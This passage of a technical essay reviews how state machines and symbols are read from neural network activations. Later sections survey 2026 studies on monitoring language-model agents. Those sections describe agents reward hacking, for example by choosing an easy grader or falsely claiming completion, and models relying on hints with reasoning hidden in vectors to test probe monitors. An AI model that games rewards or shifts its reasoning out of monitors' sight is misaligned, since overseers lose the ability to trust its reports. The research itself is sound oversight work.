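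If the observer pools the records of wheels of every speed, checking whether a sentence belongs to the collection means counting the r's, however many there are, and comparing them with the l's. No finite state machine can do this. The collection needs a context-free grammar, which is equivalent to a state machine with a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols that the machine can read only from the top. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length. One stack is no longer enough, and the collection needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful. Kolen and Pollack conclude that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system. Kolen calls this the observers' paradox.

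The example is weaker for a single wheel. At a fixed speed, a wheel produces at most three different sentences with two regions and seven with three regions, so a finite machine can list them all. Kolen and Pollack answer this with a single system whose speed drifts slowly and chaotically. Its runs of r's also match its runs of l's in length, over a wide range of lengths.

An agent also differs from a wheel in that it has inputs and actions the observer doesn't choose. The question therefore has a definite answer under Kolen's own definition of a state. Two histories in the maze are equivalent if the agent would act identically after both, whatever inputs followed. Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out, a finite machine can reproduce such behaviour exactly only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such machine is then unique and has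 one state for each class. So two researchers who extract fully correct machines and merge all equivalent states must get the same machine, however they divided the hidden states. If their merged machines differ, at least one makes a wrong prediction that some experiment would reveal.

This weakens Kolen's third step, but much of the fourth still holds. The smallest machine depends only on the agent's behaviour, so we can't use it to tell where its states appear in the network's hidden state, or whether they appear there at all. This matters to someone who keeps the network running and wants to know how it works, though Kolen grants that it doesn't matter to an engineer who extracts a machine and throws the network away.

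### Why noise can force a network to have separate regions

The main reply to Kolen is a theorem about networks that work reliably despite disturbances. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook page on recurrent networks, the result applies to robust computations. The page also lists what has to be true for a network to behave as a given machine:

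- Each state of the machine has its own region of hidden states, and the regions don't overlap. They need not cover every possible hidden state.
- The network starts in the region of the machine's starting state.
- On each input, every point in a region moves into the region of the machine's next state.
- Every point in a region gives the output that the machine gives in that state.

Kolen's chaotic network fails the third condition for small regions like his ball of starting points, because they soon stretch across several others.

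A memory unit can meet these conditions. Suppose that in the corridor unit m follows the rule

m_t = σ(10 m_{t−1} − 5), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z})

and that noise then moves the result by up to 0.08, without taking it below 0 or above 1. If m is at least 0.9, the rule returns at least σ(4), or about 0.982, so m is still above 0.9 after the noise. If m is at most 0.1, the rule returns at most 0.018, so m stays below 0.1. The agent can therefore remember the cue along a corridor of any length. Provided that m starts in one of the two regions, it never takes a value between 0.1 and 0.9, and every cut in that range gives the same symbols. In this case the two levels are a property of the network, and the observer's choice of cut makes no difference.

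If noise could bring the agent to the same hidden state after a left cue and after a right cue, the agent would behave identically from then on and turn the wrong way in one of the two cases. A robust agent never makes this error, so the hidden states it can reach after a left cue must be separate from those it can reach after a right cue. Noise also gives each of these sets a minimum size. With noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, a single unit that ranges from 0 to 1 has room for only about ten separate intervals. A robust network can therefore have only finitely many states that make a difference to its behaviour.

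Casey's original proof of this last point was wrong. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, noticed that it assumed a bounded range can hold only finitely many separate regions. That is false if the regions can shrink. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. Casey acknowledged the error and published a new proof in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

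Casey's result assumes that the noise has a fixed maximum size and that the network never errs. Maass and Orponen dropped both assumptions. They allowed almost any continuous distribution of noise and required only that the network be right with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Such a network can still recognise only sets of strings that a finite state machine can recognise.

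A network can do much less than a finite machine, however, if its noise is occasionally large. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that no recurrent network with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and has no maximum, can tell, for strings of every length, whether a string began with a 0. In the maze, this corresponds to remembering the cue. Each noisy step shrinks the difference between the distributions of the network's states after the two cues by at least a fixed factor, until the difference is too small to use. If m has a 0.1% chance of switching level at each step, the memory is correct 99% of the time after 10 steps but only 57% after 1,000. A two-state summary would be nearly exact in short corridors and useless in very long ones.

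These theorems describe what a network must be like if it performs a finite-state computation, but they don't show that a particular trained network performs one. The regions may also be curved and span many units, so a cut on m could miss them even where they exist. One can test whether the theorems are relevant to an agent by slightly disturbing its hidden state at random steps and checking whether its later actions change. If they often do, the extracted states are open to Kolen's objection.

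### Networks that count or hold a continuous value

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that a recurrent network can reliably represent the states of a finite machine as regions. But they also report that such networks can learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages, and can generalise in ways that no finite machine can.

A single unit can count by starting at 1, halving its value for every a and doubling it for every b. It returns to 1 when the numbers of a's and b's are equal. Without noise, this works for any number of a's, and an exact state machine would need infinitely many states. But the values get closer together as the count rises. The unit is at 0.0039 after eight a's and 0.0020 after nine. If noise can shift the value by 0.001 in either direction, the unit can't reliably distinguish eight from nine. With noise, the counter is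 therefore a finite machine with reliable states only for small counts.

A table of those states would not show the rule behind them, which is that the value halves on every a and doubles on every b. The rule is shorter than the table and explains why the network fails at large counts. Weiss and colleagues extracted a machine that handled only eight levels of nested parentheses, perhaps partly because the network worked more like a counter and the machine captured only a finite part of it.

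An integrator is harder to describe with states. Suppose the maze agent has to walk back to the place where it saw the cue, so a unit d adds up the distance it has covered since then:

d_t = d_{t−1} + x_t

When the agent stands still, x is 0 and d stays at whatever value it has. The possible resting values form a continuous line, called a line attractor. Dividing the line into bins 0.1 wide breaks the third condition for a state machine. A move of 0.03 takes d from 0.01 to 0.04, which is in the same bin, but from 0.08 to 0.11, which is in the next. Bins 0.03 wide would work if every move had that length, but no finite set of bins is exact if moves can have any length.

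Casey's theorem doesn't apply here, because the network isn't performing a finite-state computation. Nothing pulls d back to its old value after a disturbance, so errors accumulate. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in d has a standard deviation of about 0.1 after 100 steps. A state machine that kept d in one of ten levels forever would overstate the agent's memory. For a unit like this, a summary is more accurate if it includes the number itself, as in "for the first 100 steps, d is usually within 0.2 of the distance since the cue".

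### Swapping values between runs

The modern dispute concerns experiments as well as recordings. Kolen and Pollack mention two older arguments that anyone can find almost any computation in almost any object. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an open physical system can be interpreted after the fact as any finite state machine. John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him must be running WordStar, a word processor, if one picked out the right parts. Such interpretations only have to fit what actually happened, so nobody can use them to predict what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key.

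Causal abstraction adds that requirement. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for research into how networks work. A researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, so that corresponding changes have corresponding effects.

In the maze, the algorithm might have one variable, "cue", aligned with m. The researcher records m at step 6 of a run with a left cue and inserts that value at step 6 of a run with a right cue. In the algorithm, the same swap changes "cue" from right to left, so the agent should now turn left. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of runs and counts how often the network does what the algorithm predicts.

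The variables need not correspond to single units. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network trained on hierarchical equality, a task that requires comparing the results of two comparisons. The network's weights don't show whether it implements the expected algorithm, but researchers have learned a lossless translation of its activations under which the algorithm fits.

This freedom to translate brings back Kolen's problem. Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily powerful. Passing the test with such a map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

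For example, suppose the maze network is untrained, but its hidden state is slightly different after every history. A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that lists all these states and attaches the label "left cue seen" to the right ones. For each swap, it can also select a hidden state that happens to lead to the turn the algorithm predicts, if one exists. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network provides only distinct states.

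Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as weighted sums of activations, which they justify with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out a dilemma. Without this restriction, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map to accept for a better fit. Keeping it relies on an assumption about the network that the test doesn't establish. For example, an integrator that stores an angle as a position on a circle has no single linear direction for the angle.

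Some swap tests are still informative despite the proof. A cut at 0.5 on m, fixed before the experiment, is too simple to contain a lookup table, and the experiment can easily contradict it. For more flexible maps, a researcher can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, or to an algorithm known to be wrong. If the fit is just as good, the map is too flexible, but if it is much worse, the trained network probably contributes something. These comparisons can identify maps that are far too flexible, but they don't settle how complex a map may be.

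### Tasks with a known hidden state

Another approach is to build tasks whose true state is known at every step and look for that state in the network. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) does this with hidden state machines. At each step, either the agent or chance picks a symbol, with equal probability in most experiments, and the symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

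In the parity task, the agent wins if the number of 1s at the end is even. Half the time, the agent picks the last symbol and can guarantee a win if it knows the parity so far. When it doesn't pick the last symbol, its chance of winning is one half. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin computes the optimum for every task by working backwards from the last step, and reports rewards as fractions of it.

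He then trains a linear probe to read the machine's true state from a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, and compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common state. A separate network of the same design, trained directly on the true states, reached 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. The design can therefore hold the state, so it doesn't explain low probe accuracy in an agent. The table shows results for parity and for the mod 3 task, in which the symbols form a binary number that has to be divisible by three.

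| Training | Task | Reward (random play) | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method (A2C) | parity | 0.66 (0.67) | +0.01 |
| Weak method, five times longer | parity | 0.67 (0.67) | +0.02 |
| Stronger method (PPO) | parity | 0.79 (0.67) | +0.13 |
| Weak method (A2C) | mod 3 | 0.51 (0.48) | +0.02 |
| Weak method, five times longer | mod 3 | 0.95 (0.48) | +0.34 |
| Stronger method (PPO) | mod 3 | 0.96 (0.48) | +0.34 |

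For comparison, agents that also learned to predict the true state during training reached +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on mod 3. The successful mod 3 agents came close to +0.36. This is roughly what Casey's theorem would suggest, although these agents are imperfect and haven't been shown to be robust. The agents that played no better than chance had no readable state.

Allchin also generated 153 new machines and trained five agents on each. He separated out permutation machines, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is a permutation machine, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. In these machines, later symbols never erase the effect of earlier ones, so the agent has to keep track of the whole history.

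| Type of machine | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

"Not recovered" means that the probe's accuracy was less than halfway from guessing to perfect. Allchin suggests that the permutation machines are hard because the reward gives little information about early choices. In parity, one later random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before.

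Agents rarely did well without a readable state. They earned a reward of at least 0.85 on only two of the 106 machines whose state the probe didn't recover. Still, these two exceptions mean we shouldn't assume that a successful agent must contain the states of the task's machine. An agent can collect most of the reward with a shortcut, and a summary based on the machine's states would then describe the task instead of the agent.

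A negative result could also come from the probe, so Allchin tried several alternatives. A probe with a hidden layer, which can read non-linear codes, left 103 of the 106 cases unchanged. Agents tend to steer the machine into a few states, which distorts the comparison with guessing, so he also tested the networks on random play. This left 102 cases unchanged and added ten. Varying the threshold for "recovered" between 0.3 and 0.7, instead of fixing it at 0.5, changed the number of cases but not the link with permutation machines. He also used a control task, a standard check on whether a probe is reading the network or learning the labels by itself.

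One of Allchin's checks bears directly on Kolen's argument. The machine a researcher writes down may contain distinctions the agent has no reason to make, so he merged states that had the same value and the same best actions for every number of steps remaining. This simplified 28 of the machines, but none changed category when he scored the probes again.

Reading a state from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In a task where the sequence has to end in 1000, the probe did well (+0.62), but the reward was only 0.41. In a similar task with the ending 101, Allchin changed the hidden state along the direction the probe had found. The agent's action changed as the machine predicts in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 4% to 7% of cases. Two of the five agents were no more sensitive to the decoded direction than to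 a random one. In seven agents that had learned to predict the true state during training, the figures were 32% to 68%, against 0% to 21% for random changes.

### The same test on a language model

Allchin repeated the tests on Qwen2.5, a family of small open language models from 2024, and describes the trial as a feasibility check. The model received each step as text, with arbitrary tokens replacing the symbols so that it couldn't recognise a familiar puzzle. It had to answer with a single action token and no chain of thought, because otherwise it could have kept the state in its own text, where a probe of the activations might miss it.

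Before the models were trained on the task, a probe could read part of the state after short sequences. With eight steps and a five-state counter, it was right 61% of the time on the model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 20% by chance, after correcting for how common each state was. With 24 steps, it was only 9 percentage points better than chance. Fine-tuning the models to predict the state didn't remove this limit. On counters with three or more states, the fine-tuned models achieved 48% to 62% of the possible improvement over chance with eight steps and 13% to 25% with 24. A model with 14 billion parameters did no better at 24 steps than one with 1.5 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run.

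In another experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model learned by trial and error to control a seven-state counter for eight steps. Allchin calculated that an agent that remembers only the most recent symbol could earn at most 0.71 of the optimal reward, compared with 0.76 for two symbols and 0.96 for four. In five of six training runs, the model's reward rose to between 0.95 and 1.05 of the optimum (values above 1 are sampling error). The reward then fell in all five runs, and in four of them it dropped below the level of random play.

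The probes did not follow these changes:

| Saved model | Reward | Probe accuracy (chance 0.14–0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Near the peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 15 iterations later | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| After a collapse, in another run | 0.06 | 0.78 |

A probe could easily read the state from a model that hadn't yet learned the task and from one that could no longer do it. A pretrained model's activations contain a lot of information about its recent input, whether or not the model needs it, so finding the right state there is weak evidence about how the model chooses its actions. Allchin recommends comparing a trained model's probe with the same probe on the untrained model instead of with chance. Even by that standard, the model would seem to have lost the state 15 iterations after its peak, while it was still earning a high reward.

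### Two hidden rules and a sparse autoencoder

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used a task with a known hidden variable, but they looked for features instead of probing for a state. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each one into one of four buckets. One of two rules decides which bucket accepts which shape:

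| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent, a six-layer transformer, never sees the rule. Since the rules disagree about every shape, one accepted or rejected move is enough to identify the one in use. In the games Tan and colleagues show, the agent first tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection. Its weights are frozen during these games, so it must work out the rule from the history of moves.

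The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations and looked for features that match the shape or bucket of the current move. They kept every feature that was right at least 80% of the times it was active, then measured how often at least one of the matching features was active when a given shape or bucket was part of the current move. This was 79% of the time for shapes and 100% for buckets.

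Combining features this way makes the result look better than it is. Suppose three features are all active on the same 40 correct decisions, and each is also active on 10 wrong ones when the others are inactive. Each feature is right 80% of the time, but the group is right on only 40 of 70 decisions, or about 57%. Tan and colleagues also report accuracy for the group. When at least one feature for a given bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time, and the figure for shapes was 72%.

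These features also don't show that the agent represents the rule. Each action is a choice of shape and bucket, and the autoencoder was trained partly to reconstruct the agent's preferences among actions, so we should expect features that match actions. Tan and colleagues report no interventions and no comparison with an untrained agent or shuffled labels. They describe some individual features that seem closer to a strategy. One is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time, as expected of a first guess. But that feature covers only one shape and one bucket. A feature for "rule 2 is in force" would have to be active for all four shapes when the agent follows rule 2, and for none when it follows rule 1. Switching it on during a rule 1 game should make the agent choose the rule 2 bucket for every shape left on the board.

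## Activation symbols in agents built on language models

Inside the maze agent's recurrent network, only the hidden state can carry the cue from step 3 to the turn at step 10. A transformer has no such bottleneck. At each layer it computes a vector v_s for every token s, and token i receives a weighted sum of the vectors of all tokens up to and including itself:

a_i = Σ_{s ≤ i} w_is v_s

The weights w_is add up to 1 and depend on the tokens' content. This operation, called attention, gives a token direct access to information from any earlier token.

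Suppose a language model plays the maze through text, and the observation at step 3 includes "An arrow points left." When the model writes its move at step 10, a layer can put 60% of its weight on the word "left", seven steps back, even if no token in between carries the cue. A probe for the left cue, read at the last token of each step, could then give this invented trace:

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
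|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe's output is high only at steps 3 and 10. In a recurrent network, the gap between them would mean that the agent had lost the cue or was keeping it where the probe couldn't read it. In a transformer, it means only that the tokens in the gap don't show the cue, so a falling edge doesn't mark forgetting and the length of a high interval doesn't measure how long the agent remembers the cue.

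Interventions also become harder. Holding the probe's direction at zero from step 4 to step 9 would not change the turn, because the model can still retrieve the cue from step 3. A researcher would have to change the activations at the word "left" and at every later token that copied the information. If the agent wrote "I'll turn left at the end" at step 5, that text is another copy. The model permanently loses the information only if the surrounding software removes the text containing it, which may happen when a run gets long.

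A state machine built from single-token activations could look random even if the model always picks its most likely token, because the agent's next move depends on the whole context, which grows with every token. Two runs can have nearly identical activations at step 7 and still turn in opposite directions at step 10.

Lubana and colleagues showed that a single token's activations reflect much of the preceding text. However, a low reading is much weaker evidence than a high one.

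### Reading each token, each sentence or each action

If an agent takes 20 actions and writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each, one signal has 6,000 values at the token level, perhaps 300 at the sentence level and 20 at the action level. The choice of time step also changes what a formula means, because "within two steps" could refer to two tokens or two actions.

Token-level readings show most precisely when a change occurs, but many of the changes they show follow the wording. Autoencoders that model time reduce these fluctuations but don't eliminate them. Action-level readings match the points at which the agent affects its environment, but each must summarize hundreds of values. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compute five numbers per step: the mean, the last token's value, the mean over the final fifth of the tokens, the difference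 between that late mean and an early one, and the slope over the final fifth.

A step of ten tokens might have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the last value is 0.8. In reverse order, the values have the same mean, but the last one is 0.1. A summary that kept only the mean would be the same for the growing signal and the fading one.

Sentences are a compromise. A sentence often contains one claim or decision, but tool commands and code have no clear sentences. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* shows why readings within a step are useful. Its probes can often read a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning, and stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. An action-level trace would record such a decision later than the model made it.

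### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models skip written reasoning. After reading the prompt, the model feeds its final-layer activation back as the next input, in place of a word. It repeats this for a few steps and then writes its answer. The intermediate results exist only as vectors, and nobody can recompute them from text the model wrote. This makes the model more like a recurrent network, although each step can still attend to all the earlier ones.

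Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether this design makes a model harder to monitor. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. One answers immediately, one writes its reasoning, and two (CODI and SIM-CoT) reason in hidden vectors. SIM-CoT also has a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a written step.

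The monitors had to detect reliance on a hint. The researchers gave each model the same question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. They used correct hints because a model that repeats a wrong hint would be easy to catch from its answer alone. Not all the models relied on hints at first, so the researchers trained them to.

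Probes on the activations at the answer tokens were the most consistent monitors. The table gives their AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The values for familiar data are calculated from the changes Ferreira and colleagues report, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Reasoning | Maths, familiar | Maths, new dataset | Questions, familiar | Questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
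| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In maths, hidden reasoning reduced monitorability very little. On new question-answering data, the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning.

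Written reasoning helped a text monitor mainly when it contradicted the answer. In maths, the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of the cases where the model relied on a hint and 4% of those where it didn't. The gap was smaller in question answering, at 26% and 7%, because a model can find plausible support for many answers. In maths, translating the hidden vectors into words gave a text monitor almost as much information as written reasoning did. This was not true in question answering, where SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same empty pattern, starting with "People", every time.

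The best probes read the answer tokens, and their decisions depended mostly on the predicted answer. They therefore detect hint-reliance when the model is already answering, and don't provide a trace of its reasoning. Probes restricted to the hidden reasoning steps also recovered part of the signal, more in maths than in question answering. The study covers one small model and one behaviour, and doesn't cover architectures that repeat layers, such as the looped transformer in GPT-6 Astra.

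### Named elements joined by rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the other studies here to a readable summary of a language model's activations. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools", and combines them into written rules. The rule for tax scams is "threaten and taxation", and the rule for phishing is "create content, and also tell someone to click, ask them to provide something, or deal with personal information".

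To build a detector for an element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples. They asked the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small recurrent network, reading five tokens at a time, to give a probability for each element. To set the probability thresholds, they used 50 misuse conversations from each category and left these conversations out of the test.

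GAVEL counts an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window, which was usually the whole conversation, so its rules ignore the order of elements. If T stands for "build trust" and P for "payment tools", a rule can express F T ∧ F P, which means that both occur at some point, but not F(T ∧ X F P), which requires P to come after T. A shop assistant that takes a payment and then reassures the customer satisfies only the first formula.

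Errors also accumulate over long windows. Suppose a detector fires wrongly on 0.1% of five-token segments, independently. In a 2,000-token conversation, it would fire wrongly at least once 33% of the time, and two such detectors would both do so 11% of the time.

The tests covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless conversations) of 0.96 and a false alarm rate that rounded to zero. A classifier trained on activations from whole misuse categories had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and a false alarm rate of 7%. This is good evidence that small named elements work better than one broad label.

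The false alarm rate was worse on ordinary conversations, at 0.8% on one collection and 8.8% on another, UltraChat. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a rate of 8.8% would produce about 88 false alarms for each harmful conversation.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples that define the elements and the main test conversations, so a shared style may have helped the detectors. Some results suggest otherwise. GAVEL still detected 86% to 98% of cases in Spanish and Mandarin, although its examples were in English. When the researchers diluted harmful conversations with harmless chatter, the detection rate of GPT-4, used as a judge, fell to 12% in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category.

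However, GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of these dialogues, so the tests show that GAVEL can recognise harmful text as a model processes it, but not that it can predict what an agent will do next. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection, so their results don't show whether changing an element would change the model's behaviour.

### Steps labelled as succeeding or failing

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, study agents that act. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on expert runs in two text environments. ScienceWorld sets simple experiments, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, and ALFWorld sets household tasks. The method assigns each step one of two symbols, "success" or "failure":

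1. From the situation after step t, let the agent finish the task several times. The average final reward r is the step's score.
2. Compare r with the scores of calibration steps already classed as successful. The value p_s is (1 + the number of these with a score of at most r) / (n + 1), where n is their total number.
3. Compute p_f in the same way from the failing steps, counting those with a score of at least r.
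4. Label the step "success" if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and "failure" in the opposite case.

Suppose there are 99 successful and 99 failing calibration steps, and that 39 of the successful ones score at most 0.8 and 4 of the failing ones score at least 0.8. A new step with a score of 0.8 then has p_s = 0.40 and p_f = 0.05, and it is labeled a success because only p_s is above 0.1. If both values were above 0.1, or both below, the step would get no label, so a trace can have gaps at the steps where it is unclear how the run is going.

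The researchers use conformal prediction to bound each kind of labelling error at 10%. This guarantee assumes independent draws, but steps of the same run share a task and a history, and their scores average over many of the same possible futures. The 277 calibration runs in ScienceWorld might provide about 2,770 steps, but much less evidence than 2,770 independent steps would.

Taking one step per run and calibrating each time step separately would solve that problem for runs from the same source, but the bound would then apply to each step rather than to a whole trace. If errors were independent and occurred at the maximum rate the bound allows, a run of ten successful steps would contain at least one wrong label 65% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 165 ScienceWorld tasks of unfamiliar kinds that the researchers used as a second test set, and it assumes that the calibration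 steps were sorted correctly to begin with.

Linear probes then predicted the labels from the activations at the last token of each step. They were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones and 60% to 95% on ALFWorld.

These figures appear to come from very few examples. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test steps, and the ScienceWorld values are consistent with about a dozen steps. With 15 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 51% to 91%. Kaur and colleagues also report an accuracy of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67 for the same probe. This is impossible, since a perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. The tables for the two ScienceWorld test sets are probably mixed up. The results are promising, but they can't establish how well the probes work without a comparison to always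 guessing the more common label.

The researchers also added the "success" direction to the agent's activations at step 3. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a standard training method, and they call the result preliminary.

### The same score can mean different things

Wilhelm and Kao track a reward-hacking score from *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which used it on text generation. Reward hacking means collecting reward without doing the intended task. At each token, a classifier uses sparse autoencoder features to estimate whether they come from a model trained on examples of hacking or from one trained on harmless data.

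The new study applies the score to agents in a version of ALFWorld with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. It covers three model families, with the clearest results for Qwen. Its Qwen agents differ in how much of their training data consisted of hacking examples:

| Hacking examples in training | Mean score | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
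|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The agent with the highest score rarely cheated. The summary "when the score is high, the agent takes a shortcut at the next step" would be wrong on almost all of that agent's steps. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score reflects a general tendency that leads to action only in some situations. They also give a total exploit rate of 45% for the 50% mixture. This seems to count each choice of the easy grader twice, because the 184 exploits they report across all five agents match the lower rates in the table.

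They then tried to predict the next action by combining the score with entropy and with context, such as the previous action and the amount of reasoning allowed. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For bad actions of any kind, which made up 53% of the total, the score alone improved average precision by only 0.02 over random ranking. Entropy alone improved it by 0.10, and all the predictors together improved it by 0.16.

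Context helped much less for the exploits themselves. The score alone had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the full set of inputs. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps by the score alone caught 68% of the exploits, compared with 60% for the full set.

About three quarters of the exploits came from the agent with the 50% mixture, so part of this success may reflect differences between agents. The score also predicted exploits for that agent alone, with an AUROC of 0.83 in the best of several settings.

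The score doesn't consistently rise before a risky action, so a rise would be an unreliable warning. Subtracting the hacking direction from the activations reduced shortcuts in some of the agents trained on mixtures, but not in every setting.

### Success and failure in 500 robot runs

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) go furthest in finding edges. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, they ran OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs.

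A predictor estimated the chance of failure from sparse autoencoder features averaged over the last 40 steps. To test whether its warnings came in time, the researchers restored saved moments of the failed runs and let the robot continue from each one four times. The point of no return is the moment after which these continuations almost never succeed. Before that point, the predictor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79).

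| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

No threshold gives a monitor that is both early and reliable. A gradual rise in the estimated chance of failure was more useful than sudden jumps, because 83% of the jumps came when recovery was already very unlikely.

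Rogers and colleagues looked for lasting rises in the activation of individual features to find out what each one responds to. At each step, they subtracted a feature's median over the previous 15 steps from its median over the next 15, a measure that a single spike hardly affects. They kept the most prominent rise in each run. In one task, feature 480 rose as the robot reached a moka pot and stayed high while the robot failed to move it. Of the 30 runs in which this feature was strongest, 29 failed.

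Three other "failure features" also had 29 failures in 30 runs, but they are less convincing because all their runs came from a single task in which the robot succeeds only 12% of the time. Choosing 30 of that task's 50 runs at random would give at most one success about 3% of the time, and the researchers had 2,048 features to choose from. Feature 480 is better evidence because its runs cover four tasks.

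A second model described what the robot was doing when a feature's activation rose. On new clips, these descriptions predicted the feature's activation with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. But feature 480 also rose in another task when the robot was holding a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning depends on the task. Rogers and colleagues treat the features as markers of success or failure, not as causes.

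OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, and the researchers recorded activations from an early layer at the image tokens. The signals therefore mainly describe the scene in front of the robot. They can still predict failure because a robot stuck against a pot usually stays stuck, but a monitor that used the camera images might do just as well.

### Three tests that found the situation instead of the action

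In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi ask whether a reading of a model's internal state can reveal a harmful action before it happens. The signal could instead reflect the prompt, the events so far or the contrast that researchers used to build it. None of the three methods tested on three model families gave a reliable early warning.

Their test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used the direction in activation space that best separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the base version. It separated the two perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the signal stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn and in all 342 cases where the testers started an unsafe text and the model continued it. By the calculation used earlier for runs without a counterexample, the detection rate for such continuations is probably below 1%. A lower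 threshold might have caught some of them, but the original one worked only for telling the two models apart.

This result is most relevant to Wilhelm and Kao, whose score also comes from a contrast between two trained models. Their agent with the highest score rarely cheated, which fits the idea that the score partly detects how a model was trained. Their results within a single agent suggest that the score also contains some information about the next action.

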